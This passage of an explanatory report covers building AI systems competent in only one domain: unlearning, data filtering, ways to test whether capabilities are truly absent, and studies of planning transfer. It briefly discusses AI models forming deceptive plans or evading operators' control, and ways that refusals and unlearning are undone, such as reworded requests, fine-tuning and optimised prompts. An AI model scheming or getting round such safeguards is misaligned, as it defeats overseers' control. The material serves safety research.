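# Building AI systems that are competent in only one domain

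## What a narrowly competent AI system is and why one might build it

A narrow AI system performs well in one domain and is not competent in others. A domain is a bounded set of tasks and subject matter, such as chess, virology or Python code. The best chess programs beat every human player but cannot write a letter or read an X-ray. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, is any good at chess at all, given that it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better.

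Most AI that people encounter today is fairly general. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, uses one set of internal numbers to translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and a language model is well towards the general end of the scale. Some developers and researchers want systems that are just as strong in one domain but weak everywhere else. This is easy to achieve in chess, because a chess program only has to deal with chess. It is harder in drug design and software engineering, because doing them well requires planning: forming subgoals, tracking the state of the work, keeping to a distant goal and checking results. Together these abilities make up general planning skill, and a system that has it for one purpose may be able to use it for another.

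### How training puts abilities into a network

A neural network is a long calculation that combines input numbers, such as an encoded sentence, with a large store of other numbers, called parameters, to produce a result. A large language model has billions of parameters or more. They start out random, and training adjusts them automatically.

To adjust them, the training program needs a loss, a single number for how wrong an output was. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The program then works out the gradient, which lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Every parameter moves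 a small step the other way:

new θ = old θ − η∇L

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The developer repeats this update with new batches of text for as long as they are willing to pay for computing time.

Developers of language models apply this procedure in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text that mixes court rulings, chemistry textbooks and cookery blogs. Supervised fine-tuning can use the same loss on a much smaller set of requests paired with the answers the developers want. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model produces whole attempts at a task without being given the answer, a checker scores the results (for example, by whether code passes its tests), and the update makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more probable. This strengthens any way of working that raises the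 score, which on a long task is likely to include splitting the task up and checking the parts.

A model's parameters are not labelled by subject, so a training step that improves its prediction of chemistry text may also change parameters it uses for law or cookery. This is the first difficulty in building a system that is strong but narrow.

### A missing ability, a refusal and a missing tool

Suppose someone asks three AI systems to break into a company's server, and all three fail. The first never learned anything about network security. The second learned plenty about it in pretraining, but fine-tuning made refusal its most likely response to such requests. The third has the ability and was not trained to refuse, but its operator gave it no internet connection.

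The untrained system, the refusing system and the disconnected system all give the person asking the same result, but they differ greatly in what it would take to change that result. The untrained system needs further training before it is of any use to an intruder. The refusing system may need only a reworded request, or a little fine-tuning that reverses the earlier fine-tuning. The disconnected system needs only to be reconnected. Refusals and restricted tools are worth having, but they leave the competence in the parameters, so only the untrained system is narrow. An absent ability and a suppressed one can also look alike from outside, so telling them apart takes more than asking a question and reading the answer.

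### Knowledge and skill

A system may lack knowledge, meaning facts about a subject, or skill, meaning a way of working that applies to many subjects. Suppose a system can read ordinary text and has been trained to run a freight network, but its training data contained no virology. It has become good at breaking up a large job, noticing when a step has failed and finding another way to proceed. It can't explain how to culture a virus, but if a user puts a virology textbook into its input, it may be able to treat the culture as another job with steps, dependencies and checks. Conversely, a system might be able to recite the whole textbook but lose track of what it is doing at the fourth step of a laboratory protocol.

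A developer can keep knowledge of virology out of an AI system that plans freight, but a textbook containing that knowledge is easy to download. Whether the system's planning skill would carry over to virology depends on transfer, the change that training in one domain makes to performance in another. Only experiments can show whether it would.

### Reasons for wanting narrow systems

The most obvious reason to build a narrowly competent system is safety. If a model has no competence in virology, users can't extract any with clever prompts, and neither can someone who steals the parameters. A developer can also reserve a system competent in biology for vetted laboratories that need it, and offer other customers a system without that competence.

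Narrow systems should also be easier to check. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler observes that a stable product with a specific purpose is well suited to extensive testing before release. Testers can check a translation system by looking at its translations, but for a general agent they have to consider everything it might do and, according to Drexler, whether its goals give it an incentive to deceive.

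Cost is another reason to specialise. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, a 2023 review of the earlier report in the light of language models, Drexler notes that specialising a model for a task brings better performance, cheaper models and more reliable behaviour. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists must outperform generalists, because a finite energy budget leaves less for each task as the number of tasks grows. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. The theorem supports their argument less than it seems to, because it covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern. The tasks people care about share a lot of structure, and a model that learns the shared part once needs fewer resources for each task. The success of general language models would be hard to explain otherwise.

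Preferring narrow systems need not mean giving up most of AI's benefits. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in Keep The Future Human that people can get huge benefits from narrow systems, from general systems that only answer questions, and from systems made of parts that humans can monitor and understand.

### Drexler's proposal of many bounded services

When Drexler wrote the 2019 report, studies of very advanced AI mostly pictured a single agent that learns, plans and acts in pursuit of some goal. Drexler started instead from how AI is developed. Research and development consists of tasks and produces systems that perform tasks, so developers can use those systems to automate research and development bit by bit. In his account, this leads to "comprehensive AI services", a growing stock of systems with bounded jobs that together can do whatever a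 general agent could, including develop further services. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), writes that such services would "just sit around algorithmically mapping inputs to outputs in a specific domain."

The proposal depends on separating the ability to learn from the ability to perform a task, which go together in people. In a later essay, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler writes that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. A developer can train a model, test it, and then deploy it so that it does its job without learning anything more. A translation service, for example, does not need to include the systems used to develop AI.

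Drexler's favourite example is translation, where the system takes in text, outputs text and then the episode ends. Drexler is happy for the translator to have deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since all of it could improve the translations, and sees no reason why such knowledge should by itself lead to strategic behaviour. That may well be right, but such a translator is not a narrow system, because its competence may be broad even though its task is bounded. Of the ways Drexler lists to constrain a system, limiting the information it gets, distilling a large model into a smaller one and training specialists on focused curricula all restrict what is in the parameters. Dividing a complex task among several specialists restricts only what each one is asked to do.

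Drexler concedes in the report that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that a world full of capable services would make dangerous agents easier to build. The 2023 review makes a larger concession. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general technology turned out to translate, summarise, converse and write code. Developers now mostly build specialised systems by adapting a general one. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent restatement, safety comes largely from how the work is organised. Competing models propose plans, humans choose among them with advice from AI, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with defined authority and resources. The restatement therefore offers less support than the original report for building systems that lack dangerous competence, as opposed to systems with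 a limited role.

### Many skills or one faculty

Whether strong narrow systems are possible at all depends partly on what competence is, and here people disagree sharply.

One side holds that competence is a collection of separable skills. Drexler argues that even a perfectly general learning algorithm would make it possible to learn any given competence without guaranteeing that a system learns it, because time, information and computing resources are always limited. Training a system hard for one task concentrates its abilities on that task. Goldfeder and colleagues apply the idea to people, arguing that humans seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. In their view, evolution shaped humans for the tasks that survival required, and they do badly outside that range. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that the brain can in principle learn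 anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that nobody has enough of these, and that a brain with finite memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a different goal from people who want narrow systems for safety, though. They want a machine that can quickly learn to exceed humans at anything important. Such a machine would be far from narrow, because it could become a specialist in any domain.

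The other side holds that skill at reaching distant goals is one faculty, and that a developer cannot confine it without ruining it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues this briefly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of a list first posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022. He says that the procedures training finds most easily for the problems people want solved also work on problems people would rather leave alone. For example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The example works well because colour has nothing to do with driving, but it leaves open how many of the boundaries developers care about are like colour. Chess and virology, for instance, differ more than red and blue cars do.

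Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has made a related argument that an AI system might arrive at a deceptive plan through innocent habits of thought, such as looking at a problem from another angle, or solving a simplified version and applying the solution to the original. He argues that training those habits away would make the system much less intelligent.

The most detailed argument comes from Thane Ruthenis in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of Yudkowsky or Soares. In outline, Ruthenis argues that the world is too big to fit in any mind, so a capable mind has to work with simplified models, and the models at one level behave nothing like those at the next (a ball does not follow the rules of its particles). No one can know in advance what the next model will need to look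 like. A generally capable mind must therefore be able to build models of any kind, and must have a planner that can take any such model and any goal and work out what to do. Ruthenis calls this planner general intelligence, and argues that a system either has it or lacks it, much as a computer either can or cannot run every possible program.

This creates a dilemma for narrow systems, such as one built only for mathematics. Objects in different fields of mathematics behave very differently, so inventing a new field requires mastering unfamiliar objects. A system that can do this also has the machinery to invent strategic deception. As the post puts it, you "can't have a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer." Ruthenis thinks a system that can't master unfamiliar objects would not be much use. Deleting the unwanted abilities afterwards would not help, because a system with the general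 planner could build them again.

Commenters under the post objected to the analogy with computers, arguing that very simple devices can run every possible program and that computers crossed that threshold decades ago without any leap in intelligence. Ruthenis answered that the threshold is only a precondition and that the planner is what matters. That reply saves the argument but removes its best evidence, because the main reason to expect planning to be all-or-nothing was that computation is. The evidence from human psychology is mixed. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common faculty, but dyscalculia can severely impair someone's arithmetic and leave the rest of their intelligence intact.

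Another reply is that, whatever the nature of intelligence, a bounded system need only be good enough for a limited job. A drug-design system has to propose molecules that work, but it does not have to found a branch of mathematics or have the grasp of politics and persuasion that would help it evade its operators' control. Developers could therefore aim above the threshold where a system becomes useful and below the higher one where its combination of abilities becomes dangerous. Even if planning is a single faculty, a system with a modest amount of it might fall between the two. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very valuable to biologists but cannot outwit people.

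Yudkowsky calls this sort of plan the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. MIRI's list gives the example of a sponge, which is safe but does nothing to stop another developer from building a dangerous system six months later. Yudkowsky thinks that no system weak enough to be safe could stop them. This argument has force as a point about strategy, but it gives no reason to think that a narrow drug designer is impossible, and a company that wants new drugs may be content with one. Ruthenis's dilemma is the real challenge to feasibility, especially for jobs that require invention. How serious it is depends on things researchers can measure, such as how far training in one domain improves planning in others, and whether models use the same internal parts to reason about different subjects.

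### Five families of method

Developers who want a narrow system can train a new network from scratch on data from a single domain. They can also use data filtering, which means training a general model but leaving chosen documents or words out of its training data. They can turn a general model into a specialist by fine-tuning it, by distillation (training a student model to match a teacher model's outputs) or by pruning (deleting neurons or other parts of the network). Gradient routing controls which parts of the network each training example updates, so that developers can later remove the part that learned an unwanted domain. Developers can also try to make a finished general model lose one chosen capability, which researchers call unlearning.

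## Setting the boundary and the tests before building

A developer who wants a narrow system first has to write down which abilities it must have and which it must lack, then collect examples of the former (the retain set) and the latter (the forget set). Researchers use these names even when the system never learns the unwanted material. The developer also needs examples of material that is close to the forget set but that the system should still handle. Removing medicine from a language model is unlikely to harm its knowledge of Roman history, but it may well harm its knowledge of biology.

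Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, worked with this boundary. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute and tried to keep it out while preserving biology. Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, treatments, drugs, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurology, but leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery. They took this definition, which few doctors would share, mostly from the topics in the medical question sets that they later used as tests. That makes their results easier to interpret, but a model could lack "medicine" in this sense and still know a lot about pregnancy.

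The format of the examples can also distort the results. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used scientific papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics as forget sets. A model trained on no scientific papers will do badly on all of these, partly because it hasn't learned conventions such as citations and section headings. Roland and colleagues therefore trained every model on some general scientific papers, processed in the same way, so that the remaining differences would reflect the subject.

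### How the choice of boundary changes the job

Subjects such as virology are the easiest domains to keep out of training data, because a document usually has an identifiable subject. Even so, a document that contains the word "virus" may be about computer viruses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a list of terms from about 24,000 biology documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. This flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless, so they also trained a classifier to review the flagged documents and restore some. Closely related fields include immunology, vaccine research and general molecular biology, so a broader definition of virology protects against more misuse but also does more damage to the model's knowledge of medicine.

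A system that doesn't know Spanish need not be ignorant of much else, because most facts available in Spanish are also available in other languages. But Spanish is closely related to Portuguese and Italian, which limits what the developer can achieve. A system fluent in Portuguese will understand some of a Spanish newspaper even if its training data contained no Spanish. Spanish also appears in quotations on English pages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from occasional snippets in them. A developer who sorts whole documents by language would miss such snippets.

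A developer who wants to remove a system's ability to write Python has to decide why. Roland and colleagues tried to remove Lisp, a less common programming language, while keeping the mainstream ones. Lisp stood in for a company's private code, which a developer might reasonably want only some users' systems to understand. Removing Python to prevent hacking would make much less sense, because a system that writes good JavaScript can do most of what a Python programmer can. If the objection is to programming in general, the forget set has to include every programming language and perhaps some logic and mathematics.

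Setting a boundary for planning is even harder. Recipes, chess commentaries, repair manuals and detective novels all contain planning, so developers can't exclude it by leaving out one set of documents, and the system needs it for its own job. The boundary has to separate uses of the same skill, such as planning freight and planning everything else. Both sets must then consist of tasks, and the closely related material might be reading, arithmetic and one-step reasoning about other subjects, which a freight planner could keep without harm.

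Wherever the boundary is drawn, the forget and retain sets may depend on each other. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that most tests assume the two sets are independent. If they aren't, removing knowledge of the forget set damages knowledge of the retain set, and further training on the retain set can restore what was removed.

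### The compute ratio and the compute slowdown

The simplest measure of how well a language model knows a subject is its loss on text about that subject. But losses are hard to compare. Each further drop in loss takes more training than the last, so a gap that looks small may represent an enormous difference in training, and its meaning changes with the subject and the size of the model. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into training compute. They train an ordinary model on all the data and measure its loss on each subject about a hundred times along the way. The compute ratio is the share of that model's training at which it was as good as the model under test:

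CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

Here M is the model under test, B is the ordinary model, D is a set of texts on the subject, and ℓ(M, D) is M's final loss on those texts. L is a smooth curve fitted to the measurements of B, and it gives B's loss after any number of training steps. Its inverse, L⁻¹, gives the number of steps B needs to reach a given loss.

In an invented example, the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.00 on virology papers, having passed 2.26 at step 30,000. If the narrowed model's loss on those papers is 2.26, its compute ratio is 30,000 / 100,000, or 0.3, which means it is as good at virology as the ordinary model was after 30% of its training. On the kind of curve that Roland and colleagues fit, another rise of the same size, to 2.52, would lower the ratio to about 0.1.

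Ideally, a narrow system would score 1 or more on the retain set and 0 on the forget set, but zero is unrealistic for ordinary text. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories with some topics left out entirely, and the models still had an average compute ratio of 0.78 on the missing topics, because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English. A forget score therefore means little until the developer compares it with the score of a model that never saw the forget set. The average also doesn't show which words the model has become worse at predicting. Roland and colleagues examined a few sample sentences token by token and found that removing virology raised the loss mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on the grammar around them.

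Rathi and Radford calculate a related figure, the compute slowdown, by comparing finished models of different sizes. They train ordinary models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, each on an amount of data suited to its size. They plot each model's final loss on medical text against the compute it used, with both axes logarithmic, and join the points with straight lines. They then use these lines to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as a model trained without medical text. If the filtered model used 1,000 units of compute and an ordinary one would need only 10, filtering has slowed the learning of medicine 100-fold.

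A slowdown of 100 resembles a compute ratio of 0.01, but they are not interchangeable. A large model stopped after 1% of its training may have a different loss from a small model that completed its training on the same compute. Any table that compares methods should use the same measure throughout.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of absence

Suppose a model scores 25% on a virology test with four options per question, the score expected from guessing. It may know no virology, it may know plenty but be bad at multiple choice, or fine-tuning may have taught it to scramble its answers.

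Feng and colleagues show how much a model's score can depend on the way a tester reads off the answer. They put a specially optimised string of text before each biology question given to a model that had gone through unlearning. The model scored 53.9% when they counted whichever of the letters A to D it rated most probable, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes another way a benchmark's total can mislead. A single benchmark may mix factual recall with multi-step reasoning, so one number can hide a strength in one and a weakness in the other.

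A more basic problem is that a suppressed ability can look just like an absent one, and sometimes it takes very little to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. In an earlier experiment, described in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning appeared to delete a model's ability to write stories with a twist. Its scores for twists fell almost to zero, but a second round of fine-tuning easily restored the ability.

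Capability elicitation is the effort to bring out such abilities. A tester can rephrase the questions or translate them into another language. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists both as checks on whether a model has really forgotten something. A tester can also use gradient descent to search for an effective input. Success shows that the ability exists, but *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) notes that failure does not show that it is missing, since another prompt might have worked.

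There is also no obvious point at which to stop testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that the appropriate amount of effort is still an open question. Any claim that a narrow system lacks a capability should therefore come with a statement of how hard someone looked for it.

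### Recovery training as a test

Recovery training is the most direct way to test whether a narrowed model lacks an ability or merely suppresses it. The tester gives the model a fixed amount of further training on forget data and measures how much of the ability returns. A model that suppresses virology should regain it more quickly than a model that never learned it and has to start from the beginning.

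Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jakub Łucki and colleagues tested a model after unlearning. The model scored 29.9% on dangerous biology questions, but after they trained it on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, almost equal to its 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples of other material could hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

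Recovery training can also mislead a tester in the other direction, by teaching the knowledge it is supposed to detect. Feng and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions about made-up authors, using a model released before anyone had written the questions, so it could not have known the answers. After they trained it on some of the questions, it did significantly better on others about different made-up people. The questions evidently contained regularities that gave away answers. In an unlearning test, this improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge.

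Even a prompt can add answers to a test. In another experiment that Feng and colleagues discuss, testers had optimised a prefix of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Each token carries log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so the prefix can hold about 1,500 bits. Specifying the correct option for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. The prefix therefore had room for those answers, though the calculation doesn't show that it contained them. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers declare a limit on how much information a test may add.

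As a precaution, the tester can train the model on one part of the forget set and score it on the rest. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses 10% or 30% of the set for training. It also includes a separate test in which the model trains on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the forget set. If the ability still returns, that training is unlikely to have taught it.

The most valuable precaution is to give the same recovery training to a control model that was never trained on the forget data, because without it nobody can tell how much recovery is too much. *UNO* (2025) used such a control to test image generators that had supposedly forgotten one class of picture. These generators recovered less than the control on handwritten digits, but all of them recovered more on celebrity faces, which suggests that they had retained some of the information. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends also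 comparing the models' internal activity, because a model can behave as if it had forgotten something while still containing traces of it.

The amount of recovery training also matters. Roland and colleagues use 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens, and train the model on them up to 200 times, keeping the version with the lowest loss on separate text. They say this represents an adversary with limited resources. O'Brien and colleagues train on up to 300 million tokens, nearly 600 times as much text. Any model will learn virology given enough data, even one that started with none, so a result such as "resists recovery" is meaningless unless it comes with the amount of recovery training used. Rathi and Radford instead measure how much fine-tuning it takes to catch up with an ordinary model.

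Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to put a number on the difference between drawing out an ability and teaching it. Their measure, excess description length, adds up how much worse the model does on each training answer, just before learning from it, than the finished model does on average on new questions:

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on answer i before training on it − final average loss on new questions)

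Guessing among four equally likely options gives a loss of 2 bits. In an invented example, two models start at that loss and finish at 0.2 bits per question after 1,000 training examples. One reaches 0.2 bits after three examples, so its total loss above that final level is 3 × 1.8, or 5.4 bits. The other improves steadily, so its excess averages 0.9 bits per example and totals 900 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model almost certainly had the ability already. *Bits That Count* reports this pattern in real models, where eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. However, a model may first have to learn the answer format, which causes a quick early improvement that is weak evidence of whether it already had the ability.

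### A test for planning outside the domain

All of this works best for knowledge, and Rathi and Radford note that many existing tests focus too much on knowledge and too little on capability. Someone who wants to confine a model's planning ability to one domain will need a test designed to measure planning.

If the freight planner from the previous section should be unable to plan anything else, the test tasks should come from settings no model has seen. Otherwise, a model might reproduce a plan from its training data. A tester could invent a glassworks with made-up materials, machines and rules, and write a program that checks whether each order is filled correctly. The tasks would take one, four or sixteen steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. In the longer tasks, a machine would sometimes break down and some materials would have to last until the end, so a model could succeed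 only by checking results and keeping to a distant goal.

Each prompt includes a handbook with every fact the task requires. Without it, the freight planner would fail just because it lacks information about the glassworks, and the tester might mistake that for a lack of ability. The handbook also reflects how people would use such a system. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without certain biology could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. A few questions about the handbook test whether a model can read it, and the one-step tasks test whether it can apply a rule.

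The tester needs two systems for comparison. The unmodified general model shows that the tasks are possible. The untrained control has had the same language training as the freight planner but no training in freight planning, so it shows how far reading ability alone will go. (A network with random parameters would make a poor control, because it couldn't read the handbook.)

Long tasks are harder even for a system that plans well, because small errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, that is 66% for four steps and 19% for sixteen. A score far below pⁿ suggests that the system loses track of the task, while one far above it suggests that the system notices and repairs its mistakes, which is a large part of planning.

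Here are some invented results for two freight planners built by different methods, with 200 tasks at each length:

| System | Glassworks, 1 step | Glassworks, 4 steps | Glassworks, 16 steps | Freight, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified general model | 98% | 93% | 80% | 82% |
| Untrained control | 90% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| Planner A | 90% | 43% | 4% | 85% |
| Planner B | 90% | 78% | 50% | 86% |

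The freight column is needed because a system that can't plan at all would otherwise pass. Both planners do well on freight. To measure how much planning skill a planner has outside freight, the tester divides its lead over the control by the unmodified model's lead over the control. For planner B on sixteen steps, this is (50 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 62%. If the developer decided before building anything that this share must stay below 10% at the longer lengths, planner B fails badly. Planner A's share is 6% on four steps and 3% on sixteen, and with only 200 tasks, such small leads could be due to chance.

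Planner A has not passed yet, because a low score is weak evidence here too. The tester next gives every system except planner B the same brief training on worked examples from other invented settings, such as a bakery and a theatre, and then sets them new sixteen-step glassworks tasks. Suppose the control rises to 6%, the unmodified model to 82% and planner A to 45%. Planner A's share is then (45 − 6) / (82 − 6), or 51%. The control learned little from the same training, so planner A must already have had most of the skill from freight, and it also fails. If it had risen only to 8%, its share would have been 3%, and the developer could say that its planning ability was limited to freight, at least after that amount of retraining and in settings like the glassworks.

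## How far planning skill trained in one domain spreads to others

Several research groups have trained language models to plan or reason in one setting and tested them in another, as in the previous section's hypothetical freight example. Some found no transfer, while others found sizeable gains in domains that were not in the training data.

All these language models had learned from a huge range of text before the experiment began. The results therefore apply to developers who train a general model further in one domain, and much less to those who build a system from scratch.

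### Planners that failed in new domains

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete failure of planning skill to spread between domains. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 problems solved by a conventional planning program, 4,000 in each of ten domains such as stacking blocks and ferrying cars. The problems were written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that lists the objects in a puzzle, the available actions, the conditions each action requires and the goal.

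The model then wrote plans for new problems, and a checking program counted a plan as valid only if every action was allowed when it was taken and the plan reached the goal. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 problems from the ten training domains and for none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

Each prompt contained the full rules of the domain, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. The failed plans were correctly written and seldom broke the rules, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had learned to choose legal actions, but in the new domains it couldn't combine them to reach the goal.

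Belcamino and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, starting from a partly fine-tuned model. The model wrote several plans for each problem and earned a full reward only for a plan that worked, whether or not it resembled the planning program's solution. It scored 78.1% in the training domains but still 0% in the other two.

Small changes to the text had large effects. When the researchers replaced all the names with meaningless symbols, different ones for each problem, the average in the training domains fell to 71.4%, and the score in a domain called Maintenance fell from 98% to 0%. When they instead removed the timestamps and brackets from the plans, the score for stacking blocks fell from 90% to 4%, although the actions were the same. Scores for single domains were erratic anyway (the block-stacking score went from 96% to 50% to 90% over three passes through the training data),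 but removing timestamps and brackets should have had little effect on a model that worked out the consequences of each action.

The researchers tested one small model and ran each version once. They give no score for the original model on Rover and Briefcase, so the fine-tuning may have left its planning there as bad as before or made it worse. The fine-tuning also taught the model to write a plan without first working through the problem, which is a serious handicap with an unfamiliar puzzle.

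A planner has to predict what each action will do. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained this ability in isolation in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*. They used an unmodified large language model to turn descriptions of a situation and an action into lists of numbers, then trained a network with fewer than 500,000 parameters to predict the numbers for the next situation. To test the network, they ranked 128 candidate situations by how well each matched the prediction and counted a success if the true one was in the top five, which would happen 3.9% of the time by chance.

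The network succeeded 99.7% of the time on problems it had partly seen in training and 54.6% of the time on new problems in a familiar domain. In a new domain, it succeeded 9.2% of the time after training on eight others and 6.6% after training on only one. The highest rate for a single pair of domains was 22.3%, when it trained on ferrying cars and was tested on delivering packages, which both involve carrying things between places.

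This is weaker evidence about planning than the first study. The network's input described the problem, the situation and the action, but apparently not the rules of the domain, so the network may have failed partly because it lacked that knowledge. The way the text was converted into numbers also held it back. On new problems in three familiar domains, Shlomi and colleagues raised its success rate from 56.8% to 79.4% by replacing the language model's encoding of the text with counts of short letter sequences. Still, all nine domains share a structure of actions with conditions and effects, and the network transferred almost none of it from one domain to another.

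### Mathematics, games and office work

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains. To find out why, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on mathematics alone, in two ways.

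One was imitation. A larger Qwen model wrote out solutions, the researchers kept those with correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning taught the smaller model to reproduce them. The other was reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for each correct answer. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
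| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics. Reinforcement also made it better at programming and did not harm its ability to follow instructions, while imitation made it worse at both. Both methods seem to have greatly improved its planning, and imitation did slightly better.

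However, the earlier study probably overstates the gain in planning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same untrained model scored 54.3% on the same planning test, not 10.7%. The earlier study's low starting score probably reflects how the researchers posed or marked the questions. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, Cheng and colleagues' model scored 66.1%, so the true gain is probably nearer 12 points than 55, which is still useful.

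The low starting score also distorts the summary measure that Huan and colleagues propose, the transferability index. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics:

TI = (average relative gain elsewhere / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

A second imitation model, which learned from shorter solutions, has an index of 742 on the other reasoning tests, compared with 80 for the reinforcement model. Yet the imitation model became worse at programming and at medical exam questions. The separate scores are a better guide than the index, because almost all of the 742 comes from the planning test, where a rise from 10.7% to 69.3% counts as a gain of 548%.

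Imitation probably does more damage because it pushes the model towards another model's way of writing, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces. Huan and colleagues looked at which tokens each kind of training had moved up or down the original model's ranking. When asked for an email resigning from a job, the model trained by reinforcement learning used 14 such tokens. The model trained by imitation used 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in a resignation email.

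Mathematics has a lot in common with programming and science, so skill that spreads between them may not have spread very far. Improvement from training on simple games is more surprising. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by having it play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, using reinforcement learning with rewards based on who won. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model reached 39.7%.

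Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, which was nearly the whole gain. The game is too simple to teach much mathematics, so the model must have become better at using what it already knew. Liu and colleagues found habits in its written reasoning that would help in an exam, such as going through cases one at a time and calculating expected values. The gain varied a lot between models. A larger Qwen model improved by 10.1 points, but an already instruction-trained Llama model from Meta improved by only 2.0. Some of the improvement in the Qwen models may have come from learning to write out their reasoning and finish with an answer, which many kinds of reinforcement learning could have taught them.

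Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same games and tried to increase the transfer. In ordinary self-play, a win strengthens whatever reasoning came before it, including rules of thumb that are useless outside poker. They therefore had GPT-4 score the reasoning in each game and changed the learning signal accordingly:

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here A is the usual signal from winning or losing, φ ranges from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for abstract reasoning, and ψ ranges from −1 to 1 depending on whether the reasoning developed from turn to turn. A win would barely change the model if it came from knowing that a king beats a queen, but would have its full effect if it came from listing the cases.

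After this training, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, which is only three more correct answers out of 30. Its score on a programming test rose by 10 points. But when Feng, Yin and colleagues repeated the original self-play method, the score on another mathematics competition fell from 50% to 45%. Liu and colleagues, using the same games and starting model, had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on that competition. Neither set of tests measures planning over many steps.

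*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to this report's question. It studies "goal-directed execution", which is nearly identical to general planning skill.

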